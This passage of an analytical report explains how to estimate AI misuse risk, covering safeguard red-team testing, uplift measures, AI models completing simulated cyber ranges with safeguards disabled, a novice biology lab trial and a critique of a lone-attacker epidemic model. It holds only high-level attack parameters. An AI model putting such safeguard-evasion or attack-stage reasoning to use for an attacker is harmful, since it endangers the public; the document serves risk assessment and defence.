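| The chance of success doubles | 0.02 | 2.0% |
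| Twice as many people also try | 0.04 | 3.9% |
| Each of them also tries twice as often | 0.08 | 7.7% |

The risk could rise eightfold, although an analyst who looked only at the chance of success would expect it to double. The same feedback can make a safeguard more valuable. If a safeguard cuts both the chance of success and the number of attempts to a tenth, the risk falls by a factor of 100. But a safeguard deters only people who know about it, and some of them may switch to another target or model instead of giving up.

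A successful attack can also inspire imitators. If each success leads to an average of 0.5 more, an original success and the imitations that follow it add up to an average of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 successes. If λ, the expected number of original successes a year, is 0.01, the chance of at least one success is still about 1% a year, but the expected number of successes is 0.02. An analyst who used the 1% to calculate expected harm would underestimate it by a factor of two.

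Errors in the assumed rates can affect all groups at once. Suppose ten groups each contribute 0.01 to λ, for a total of 0.1 and a 9.5% chance of at least one success per year. If the estimates are three times too low for five groups and three times too high for the other five, the true total is 0.17 and the chance is 15%. But an analyst who misjudges how attractive the attack is will probably make the same mistake for every group. The true chance could then be 26% if every estimate is three times too low, or 3% if every estimate is three times too high. Dividing the population into more groups does not reduce this kind of error.

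### Turning effort into a risk estimate

AI developers can test how much work it takes to get harmful help from a guarded model, though they cannot measure how many people want to cause harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to turn such a test into an estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one covers only novices, defined as individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. It counts an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

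Specialists write a set of harmful requests representative of what a novice would need to ask. Paid testers then try to get useful answers from the safeguarded model, and the developer records how many requests each tester gets answered and how long it takes. The testers should be more skilled than the novices, so that the test does not overstate how well the safeguards work. When the developer would have banned a tester's account, the tester continues, but the developer adds to the tester's time a separate team's estimate of how long a real user would need to get around the ban.

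The uplift model converts these times into harm. With M for the number of attempts per year, which corresponds to N × a, the risk is

risk = M × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where D is the expected damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t, and f(t) describes how much time different people are willing to invest. The integral is the average chance of success, so it takes the place of s. Experts estimate M, D, f(t) and the chance of success without AI. To estimate the chance of success with an unguarded model, they also use tests of its capabilities.

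Safeguards make each stage of the work take longer. If a novice makes Q requests per day, r requests take r/Q days with an unguarded model. With E(r) as the extra time needed to get past the safeguards,

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).

For example, 30 requests at three a day take 10 days. If the safeguards add 20 days, the novice needs 30 days to reach the chance of success they would otherwise have had after 10. A novice who gives up after two weeks would not reach it.

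The risk model's output is the risk with the guarded AI model minus the risk with no AI model. The printed formula for the risk without AI uses the success curve for the unguarded model. This seems to be a mistake, because according to the definitions it should use the curve without AI.

### An example with invented numbers

Clymer and colleagues put the parameter values for their own illustration on an accompanying website. The example here uses invented numbers. It assumes that there are ten attempts a year, that each success costs £1 billion, and that the safeguards double the time everything takes.

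| Time before giving up | Share of attempts | Success without AI | Success with unguarded model | Success with guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 4 months | 25% | 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| 12 months | 5% | 0.1% | 4% | 1% |
| Average | | 0.0075% | 0.307% | 0.0625% |

The expected loss is £0.75 million a year without AI, £30.7 million with the unguarded model and £6.25 million with the guarded one. The safeguards reduce the expected loss by about £24.5 million a year, but the guarded model still adds £5.5 million a year to the baseline. The developer would compare that increase with the largest it is prepared to accept.

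Most of the remaining risk comes from the 5% of attempts by people who persist for a year. If their share were 10% instead, with fewer people giving up after a month, the expected loss with the guarded model would be £11.25 million. The result depends heavily on this share, and experts have few cases from which to estimate it.

### What the model assumes about attempts

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and say that some are false, but that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. They assume that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks, that attempts are independent, and that AI affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. They also assume that novices make the same requests in the same order whether or not the model has safeguards, and that novices gain nothing from making more than a fixed number of requests per day.

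Taken literally, the assumption about requests could give a very well guarded model a negative uplift. Under the formula, novices keep struggling with the safeguards until they run out of time, but in reality they could stop using the model and work without AI. A developer can correct this by using the chance of success without AI as the minimum for the chance with the guarded model.

The remaining assumption is that the number of attempts per year is fixed. Under this assumption, safeguards can make people give up partway but cannot stop them from starting, and a more capable AI model does not attract anyone new. Suppose that in the example there are two attempts a year without AI, and the guarded model attracts eight more. The expected loss then rises from £0.15 million to £6.25 million, an increase of £6.1 million. A developer who assumed two attempts throughout would calculate an increase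 of only £1.1 million. Assuming ten throughout gives £5.5 million, much closer but still slightly too low.

Assuming a fixed rate of attempts is also risky when safeguards fail after release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* predicts that more people will try to evade safeguards once a model is in use. Even if most of them mean no harm, one may publish a method that novices can copy. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to keep testing after release and to fix the safeguards, or restrict access to the model, within a month of a warning that the risk will become too high. They call the one-month period arbitrary.

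To check whether a month is fast enough, they simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. In their example, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level because novices need time to make progress. But they assumed that news of the failure would not change how many people start or when. The hacking tools published in April 2017 led to two major attacks within two months. States carried out those attacks, and novices would probably be slower, but many people starting at once could still leave much less time to respond than in the simulation.

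## How much an AI model helps, and what still stands in the way

The calculation by Clymer and colleagues compares people who use an AI model with people who don't. Analysts call the difference uplift, which is the increase in what threat actors can do, or how often they do it, from having access to the model. The same model can seem to provide a lot of uplift or almost none, depending on the comparison and on which part of an attack the researchers test.

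### The choice of baseline

Suppose an attempt at some crime succeeds 3.6% of the time with a new AI model. The uplift depends on what the attacker would have used otherwise. In this invented example, the possibilities are:

| Baseline | Success with the baseline | Success with the new model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No online tools | 0.5% | 3.6% | 7.2 |
| Internet only | 2% | 3.6% | 1.8 |
| Existing AI models | 3% | 3.6% | 1.2 |

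Comparing a model with the internet alone measures everything that AI contributes. Comparing it with existing AI measures only what releasing this model would change, so it suits a decision about release. But if ten successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by a factor of 1.2, together they raise it about sixfold, even though no developer reports more than 1.2.

A competitor's release can also shrink the uplift over existing AI. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics' reply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 does equally well on a range of cyber benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). If they are right, Mythos Preview adds little for an attacker who already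 has GPT-5.5, though it might still greatly help one with no AI.

### Ways in which AI can help

AI can raise the chance that an attempt succeeds, or it can lead to more attempts.

AI can also help attackers succeed against better-defended targets, which may not raise their overall success rate. Suppose criminals attack only small firms and succeed half the time. AI then raises their chance of success to 60% at small firms, and from zero to 20% at banks. If half of their attacks are now on banks, their average success rate falls to 40%, even though they may be stealing far more.

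AI can make new kinds of attack possible. An analyst can't express this uplift as a ratio, because the baseline is zero, and has to add a new term to the sum instead.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which makes attacks faster and more numerous. It treats threats from autonomous systems as a further category. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre mainly expects more throughput. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it considers AI unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. OpenAI puts more emphasis on harder targets in its "Critical" cyber threshold, which a model can reach, for example, by carrying out new attack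 strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

A count of AI-assisted attacks does not measure how much AI helps attackers. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, organisations reported more such attacks to the NCSC in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of the attackers may have already been active and only recently started using AI, and victims may have become better at recognising it. To find the uplift, an analyst would need to know how many attacks would have happened without AI.

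### Ratios and percentage points

A ratio and a gain in percentage points can rank the same two results in opposite orders. The first row below comes from a laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), where one task was to keep a culture of cells alive and growing. The second row is invented.

| Task | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | Gain | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
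|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 13.5 points | 135 |
| A very difficult attack | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 0.9 points | 9 |

The difficult attack has the larger ratio, but AI adds 15 times as many successes to the easier task as to the difficult one. If the number of attempts stays the same, the extra harm depends on the percentage-point increase in the success rate. The ratio measures how many times larger the existing risk has become, which matters for a safety integrity level because each level covers a factor of ten.

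An analyst can't safely apply either measure to a task with a different baseline success rate. A tenfold increase is impossible for the cell task, because the success rate would exceed 100%. Adding 13.5 percentage points to the difficult attack's success rate would multiply it by 136. An analyst who uses an uplift figure from a study therefore also needs the success rates it was calculated from.

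### Multiplying the steps

Most serious attacks have several steps, and the attacker has to complete all of them. A bottleneck is a step that limits overall success, whether or not AI makes it easier.

Suppose an attack has three steps, and an attacker has a 50% chance of completing the first and a 10% chance of completing each of the other two. The chance of completing all three is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5%. If AI raises one of the 10% steps to 90%, the overall chance rises to 4.5%, and if it raises both, to 40.5%. Each improvement multiplies the chance of success by nine, but the first adds 4 percentage points and the second adds 36. Help with one hard step therefore raises the chance of success by much more when the attacker is also likely to complete the other.

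Now suppose there is a fourth step, such as obtaining a restricted material, that AI does not affect and only 1% of attackers complete.

| Effect of AI | Success with three steps | Success with the fourth step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| Raises one hard step to 90% | 4.5% | 0.045% |
| Raises both hard steps to 90% | 40.5% | 0.405% |
| Makes the first three steps certain | 100% | 1% |

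The overall probability of success cannot exceed 1%, however good the AI becomes at the first three steps. The ratio does not reflect this limit, because raising the probability of success at both hard steps multiplies the overall probability by 81 in either column.

Multiplying like this is valid only if each figure is the chance that someone who has completed the earlier steps will complete that one. Average pass rates can be misleading because a person who is good at one step is often good at others. Suppose one person in ten can complete both hard steps and everyone else fails both. Each hard step still has an average pass rate of 10%, but overall success is 5% instead of 0.5%. If AI gets nearly everyone through one of the hard steps, overall success doesn't change, because the people it helps still fail the other.

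Attackers may also be able to retry a step that fails. A 10% chance of success per try becomes a 65% chance over ten independent tries. An AI model that makes it easier to try again can therefore remove a bottleneck, even if it is no better at the step than a person. Retrying doesn't help with a step where one failure alerts the police.

### Finding the costly steps in cyberattacks

Nobody has success rates for each step of a real cyberattack, so Rodriguez and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, looked for the steps that require the most time, effort and knowledge from attackers. They analysed more than 12,000 real instances of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks, and used these and other records of attacks to choose seven common types, including phishing and malware. They then identified these bottlenecks from data on how past attacks had unfolded and from experts' estimates of what each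 stage had required.

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of AI in cyberattacks is that it could make them much cheaper. An expert may need months to find a previously unknown software flaw, which keeps some attacks out of reach for most people. Rodriguez and colleagues propose tracking the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks, as economists track inflation with a basket of groceries. Attackers, like shoppers, can switch to whatever has become cheapest, so a fixed basket would understate the fall in their costs. The researchers plan to keep updating theirs.

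The 12,000 instances show where people tried to use AI, which may not be where they most needed help. Someone who asks a model to write a routine script may save ten minutes on a step that was not a bottleneck. The data also have the same gaps as counts of banned accounts, because they come from hacking groups that Google had identified among users of its Gemini models.

Rodriguez and colleagues then tested the AI model Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges related to the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and related skills, but only 6% on exploiting flaws. They concluded that AI at the time mostly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities.

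That result is now out of date, and the weak point seems to have moved. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, reports the average success of two OpenAI models on three types of challenge:

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
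| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

If these were three independent steps of one attack, overall success would have risen from 41% to 52%, and every remaining failure would come from being detected. The challenges are separate tests, so 52% is not an estimate of success in any real attack. But the table shows how an average score can mislead, because a defender facing GPT-6 Astra would gain more from better detection than the average near 84% suggests.

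Such benchmarks also stop measuring progress once models solve nearly every problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) limits how much text a model may process on each problem in its cyber test suite. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, without the limit the latest models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate how long a task they can handle. Even a perfect score would cover only isolated skills, so an analyst estimating losses still has to ask experts how those skills translate into successful attacks.

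### Attacks on simulated networks

To test whether a model can combine its skills, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over by itself. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small company with weak defences, and the attack has 32 steps that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. By December, two OpenAI models had completed a much harder range, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the exact counts for that range.

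| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
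| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A model's chance of completing a long attack depends heavily on how reliably it completes each step. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were independent and equally hard, a model that completed each step 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its runs. At 98.4% per step, it would finish 60%. A small improvement in reliability can therefore look like a sudden jump in ability. The number of runs is also small. A model with a true success rate of 80% would still succeed in all twelve of its runs about 7% of the time.

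Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in, so the Astra models had to find their own. But both tests omit the beginning of an attack. In The Last Ones, the model starts with access to the company's network. In Zero Energy, AISI meant the models to start outside the network, but a misconfigured router let them reach internal systems without first breaking in.

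The tests also leave out human defenders. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists this among AISI's caveats for Zero Energy, which had automated protection on its computers but no security team. The network was also small, used no cloud services and had one security feature turned off. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so an attacker would first have to get around them or obtain an unguarded model of similar ability.

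Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of getting into a real company's network and, once inside, a 20% chance of finishing before the security team intervenes. A model that never fails in between would still succeed only 6% of the time. These percentages are invented, but they show that a model can perform perfectly on a cyber range and still have a low success rate against real companies.

A low success rate may be enough for an attacker who doesn't care which company falls victim. According to Help Net Security, the median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so $10,000 would pay for about 60 runs. If each were an independent attack on a different company with a 6% chance of success, the attacker would expect between three and four successes and have about a 98% chance of at least one. This estimate ignores the other costs of an attack and assumes that the developer doesn't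 ban the account.

The range results may also understate what the models can do. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls them "a floor, not a ceiling". A larger budget, better supporting software or guidance from a skilled person could all improve a model's performance. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh says the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened" targets, so the findings depend heavily on what a tester means by "hardened".

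AISI tested the models alone and did not compare people who had a model with people who did not, so these results don't measure uplift directly. A skilled criminal team might already be able to take over such a network, in which case the model would save it time and money. The same model might give a beginner some chance of success where they previously had none.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

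Hong and colleagues made this comparison in biology. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and no human help. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

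The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five people without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. If one more person with AI had succeeded, the two rates would have been nearly equal.

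The trial was too small for tasks this difficult. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, while forecasters expected 12% and 27%. The actual success rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

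After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the central tasks, the same model gives an estimate of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). It would be wrong to calculate the uplift for three tasks by cubing the 1.4, which would give nearly 3.

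People with AI also got further. At 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, the completion rate was higher in the AI group. These results are not independent, because someone who gets ahead early is counted again at each later stage, but they do suggest that AI helped people get started. The exception was the last stage of a task that involved assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong answers. A bottleneck would produce this pattern, in which AI helps at the earlier stages but has little effect on the final result.

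Real attackers could succeed more or less often than the participants in Hong and colleagues' trial. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to set one up or acquire materials. An attacker would have to do both, perhaps without attracting attention. But participants also had at most 156 hours and could not study at home. In the example based on Clymer and colleagues' model, most of the risk came from people who persisted for a year, and an eight-week trial cannot show how AI would help them.

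### The same models on computer-based tasks

A second study found a much larger effect with models from the same period. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

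The nature of the work probably explains much of the gap between 4.16 and 1.4. The choice of baseline does not, because both studies used the internet. A model can answer a written question, but it can't steady a beginner's hands, and it needs a picture to tell whether a cell culture looks unhealthy. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The studies also measured different things, and being four times as accurate on test questions does not mean completing four times as many experiments.

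In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often did better alone than novices did using them. The novices' skill with the models limited the results, so uplift could increase without any new model if people learn to use the existing ones better.

### What the trial can say about newer models

Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using models from 2026 yet. Trials are slow compared with AI development. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. That month, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have grown by a factor of about 2.4 between the end of the trial and its publication, and tenfold by December 2026. Progress in laboratory biology may be slower, but nobody can infer the uplift of a 2026 model from this trial. Hong and colleagues also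 warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate.

The internet-only result should stay valid for longer, because it does not depend on the AI model, and it limits how large the ratio can be. If 6.6% of novices complete the central tasks without AI, even a perfect assistant could multiply their success rate by only about 15. Only five people succeeded in that group, so the true limit could easily be half or twice that. The limit also covers only the laboratory work in the trial, and a newer model might help people acquire materials or lead more people to try.

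## Estimating the risk of epidemics caused by lone attackers

A laboratory trial with novices measures only part of how AI changes the risk of an attack, which also depends on how many people would try, what would stop them outside the laboratory, and how much harm they would do if they succeeded. In a 2025 report for GovAI, Luca Righetti estimated all of these for one kind of attack, in which one to five people, not directed by a state or terrorist organisation, make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

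Righetti estimates that the current chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is 0.15% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. He estimates that the chance would rise to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) if AI models reached a capability level he defines and nobody added further safeguards. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). These are averages over many years, and in nearly all of those years nobody would die from such an epidemic.

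### Six parameters and three groups

The estimate is a product of six parameters:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

It is a version of the sum over groups of threat actors, with the chance of success split into several steps. The three groups are people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (science graduates), and everyone else who could afford the equipment. Righetti's summary table gives these values for today:

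| Parameter | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: share able to make a virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| O: share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| R: people who would try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| E: chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
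| D: deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

A has the best evidence. Righetti starts with the number of people who earn each kind of degree in the United States every year. He multiplies this by the number of year groups of working age, with a discount for outdated skills, then by the share of people who could spend $10,000 to $100,000, and scales the result up to the world. For biology PhDs this gives 2,600 × 16 × 0.6 × 3.5, or about 87,000. He raised his estimate to 150,000 after comparing it with private sources.

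L was harder to estimate. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought even a biology PhD would struggle outside their own specialism, while others thought most novices could succeed. He also used answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters. The median estimates of a science graduate's chance of success were 0.8% after three months of work, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year.

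Few attackers would keep going for a year. From case studies of terrorist plots and from forecasts, Righetti estimates that half of them drop out each time the duration doubles. Of those who work for at least a month, 32% last three months, 16% last six months and 8% last a year. This means 16% stop between three and six months, and another 8% stop between six months and a year. Combining these shares with the survey's success rates gives

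0.16 × 0.8% + 0.08 × 3.5% + 0.08 × 7% ≈ 1%,

which matches his value for L. More than half of the successes come from the few who persist for a year.

O covers obstacles outside the laboratory work, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. The summary table's label for it, the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", must be a mistake, since Righetti describes nearly the same numbers as success rates in the section on O. He explains there that PhDs have the higher rate because their activities look more legitimate. For the other two groups, he gives 33% in the summary table, 26% in a later table and 50% in the text beside it. He set these values above the roughly 20% he expects for novices in general, because someone who has managed the laboratory work is probably more capable than average.

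To estimate E, Righetti multiplies a 40% chance that a suitable virus is already known, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it then spreads, which gives 16%, and he rounds this up to 20%. He relied heavily on private conversations with experts and left out details that might help an attacker. He bases D on the plentiful data on natural epidemics and gives a range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths.

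### The capability threshold

Righetti defines the dangerous level of AI capability by the results of two experiments. In one, 100 science graduates have three months and $100,000 to make a virus about as complex as influenza. Some use the best AI models available, without refusals, and the others have the internet and AI models from 2023. The threshold is a 10 percentage point increase in the success rate, for instance from 1% to 11%. In the other experiment, graduates use AI to write plans for an attack, and judges chosen by the US national security community must give the plans an average score of at least 7 out of 9. In an earlier study, teams with only the internet scored about 3.5.

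An experiment with 100 people, half of them using AI, could easily miss an effect even if AI raised the true success rate from 1% to 11%. It would have only about a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The trial by Hong and colleagues had the same weakness.

To represent AI that has passed both thresholds, Righetti changes five of the values in the table. L rises from 1% to 11% for science graduates, and he assumes that it also rises from 20% to 40% for PhDs and from 0.1% to 1% for others. He doubles R for the two groups without PhDs, because more people would try if they thought they could succeed. He leaves O unchanged because he assumes that AI's help with practical obstacles would be offset by the lower ability of the people who need AI to get through the laboratory stage. The score for attack plans therefore has no visible effect on the numbers.

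The increase in L may be too large. Everyone in the experiment would work for three months, but L is an average over all attackers, and about two-thirds of them give up sooner. If AI added 10 points for those who last three months and did nothing for the rest, L would rise by only about 3 points. For L to rise by 10 points, AI would have to help people who give up early, persuade more of them to continue, or add much more than 10 points for those who last three months.

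### Recomputing the result

Multiplying A, L and O gives the number of people who could carry out an attack. Multiplying that by R gives the number of attacks, shown here per 1,000 years:

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable people today | 20,100 | 66,000 | 66,000 | 152,100 |
| Attacks per 1,000 years today | 6.03 | 1.98 | 0.66 | 8.67 |
| Capable people with AI | 40,200 | 726,000 | 660,000 | 1,426,200 |
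| Attacks per 1,000 years with AI | 12.06 | 43.56 | 13.20 | 68.82 |

One attack in five becomes an epidemic, so the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.17% today and 1.38% with AI, compared with the published figures of 0.15% and 1.05%. Using 26% for O instead of 33% gives closer results, 0.16% and 1.14%. If O were the share of people stopped, the chance with AI would be 2.4%, which also suggests that O is mislabeled.

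The recomputed figures cannot exactly match the published ones because Righetti ran a simulation instead of multiplying single values. The simulation drew a value for each parameter from its range, multiplied these values, and repeated this 100,000 times. The published figures are the medians of the results. For the number of capable people, those figures are 89,000 today and 981,000 with AI, both lower than the recomputed ones.

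The difference is largest for deaths. Multiplying 0.17% and 1.38% by 2.5 million gives about 4,300 and 34,000 deaths a year, at least twice the published 2,000 and 14,000. This seems to be because 2.5 million is close to the mean of Righetti's distribution for D, while the median is about 1 million. Using 1 million instead gives 1,700 and 14,000 deaths a year.

Expected deaths are a mean, and a few very large epidemics pull the mean far above the median. If the simulated results roughly follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the number), the means are about four times the medians, or 8,000 deaths a year without AI and 58,000 with it. Righetti values the additional 12,000 deaths caused by AI at about $100 billion a year. At the same value per death, an additional 50,000 would be valued at more than $400 billion, so a developer who used the median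 to decide how much to spend on safeguards would spend too little.

### What drives the increase

Changing the parameters one step at a time shows how much of the increase depends on each assumption:

| Assumption added | Chance of an epidemic per year |
|---|---|
| None (today) | 0.17% |
| More science graduates can make a virus (1% to 11%) | 0.57% |
| So can more PhDs (20% to 40%) and others (0.1% to 1%) | 0.81% |
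| People without PhDs are twice as likely to try | 1.38% |

The proposed laboratory experiment would measure only the first of these changes, which accounts for a third of the increase. Almost half comes from the assumption that more people would try. These shares depend on the order in which the changes are applied, since doubling R without any change in ability would raise the risk only from 0.17% to 0.23%. If L for science graduates rose to 4% instead of 11%, and the other assumptions stayed the same, the final risk would be about 0.8%.

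AI would also make science graduates the main source of risk, instead of biology PhDs, who account for about 70% of it today. With AI, science graduates would account for 63% of the risk and biology PhDs for 18%. There are more than a hundred times as many science graduates as biology PhDs, so even a small increase in the graduates' ability can add a lot of risk.

Ability and willingness interact strongly in Righetti's simulations. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only L for science graduates rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their R rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

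### How often anyone would try

R is the share of people who would, in a given year, spend at least a month trying to make a virus in order to cause an epidemic. There is almost no direct evidence about its value. For PhDs and science graduates, the top of Righetti's range is a hundred times the bottom, and his central values are hard to reconcile with the evidence he cites.

A database of attempts to obtain unconventional weapons contains 13 relevant biological cases between 1993 and 2024, and about half of the people involved seem to have had science degrees. Many of these people may not have wanted to cause an epidemic, but other attempts may have gone unrecorded. Righetti weighs these two possibilities and estimates that science graduates made about two attempts in 30 years, giving the rate as 0.01 per million people per year. But 20 million graduates over 30 years is 600 million person-years,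 so two attempts would be a rate of only about 0.003.

Righetti also compares epidemic terrorism with plots to assassinate US presidents. There have been 32 such plots since the Second World War, which an appendix correctly gives as about one per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million. The main text mistakenly gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million, which is more than 30 times too high.

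The chosen value for science graduates, 0.03, lies between the two rates in the main text but is about ten times either corrected rate. The appendix ends with an even lower estimate of 0.001 per million, or one person in a billion, with an upper bound of only 0.02.

The higher value, 0.03 per million, could still be right. At that rate, science graduates would have made 18 attempts in 30 years instead of two, so most attempts would have to be missing from the records. Some could be missing because abandoned or foiled plots may leave no public record. Public records show about one incident involving the poison ricin every three years in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

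The choice greatly affects the result. If R is 0.001 for both groups without PhDs, and AI still doubles it, the chance of an epidemic rises from 0.12% to 0.30%. AI then adds less than 0.2 percentage points instead of 1.2, and most of that increase comes from the assumption that AI doubles the success rate of PhDs.

### What other forecasters estimated

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed a draft of the report and gave their own values for each parameter. Their median estimate was that the annual risk would rise from 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%), and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000 (550 to 250,000). The specialists expected the number of capable people to rise from 75,000 to 350,000, a smaller increase than Righetti expected. The summary on GovAI's website presents 0.1% and 0.6% as Righetti's conclusion, with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, so readers may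 see either the reviewers' percentages or his own attributed to him.

The medians don't show how widely the reviewers disagreed. On several parameters, one reviewer's entire 90% range lay above another's. The reviewers had also read Righetti's reasoning and numbers before giving their own, which probably drew their answers towards his.

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey had not seen his estimates. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI models gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Both estimates covered epidemics caused by anyone, including states and organised groups.

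The survey counts only epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people, ten times Righetti's threshold, but this makes little difference because about 95% of the epidemics in his model kill that many. Together, the two baselines would mean that lone attackers account for about half of the total risk, which seems high because organised groups have much more skill and money. Unless lone attackers are much more willing than groups to start an epidemic, either Righetti's figure is too high or the experts' figure is too low. The agreement between the two is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Righetti used the survey's answers to choose some of his values and recruited the five superforecasters from among its participants.

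According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk in 2028 after considering the results of Hong and colleagues' trial. They also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Righetti's model gives nearly the same result, with the risk multiplied by 1.9 when L for science graduates rises from 1% to 5% and nothing else changes.

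### Objections to the estimate

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review published before Righetti's report, found that research on the subject was at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in its methods and transparency. It called for a sound account of how AI could increase the risk and a robust way to test that account. Righetti partly meets this demand. He states every assumption as a number and provides an online version of the model where readers can enter their own numbers, so errors in R are easy to find and correct. But he does not test the account, and he accepts that any such estimate depends heavily on subjective judgement.

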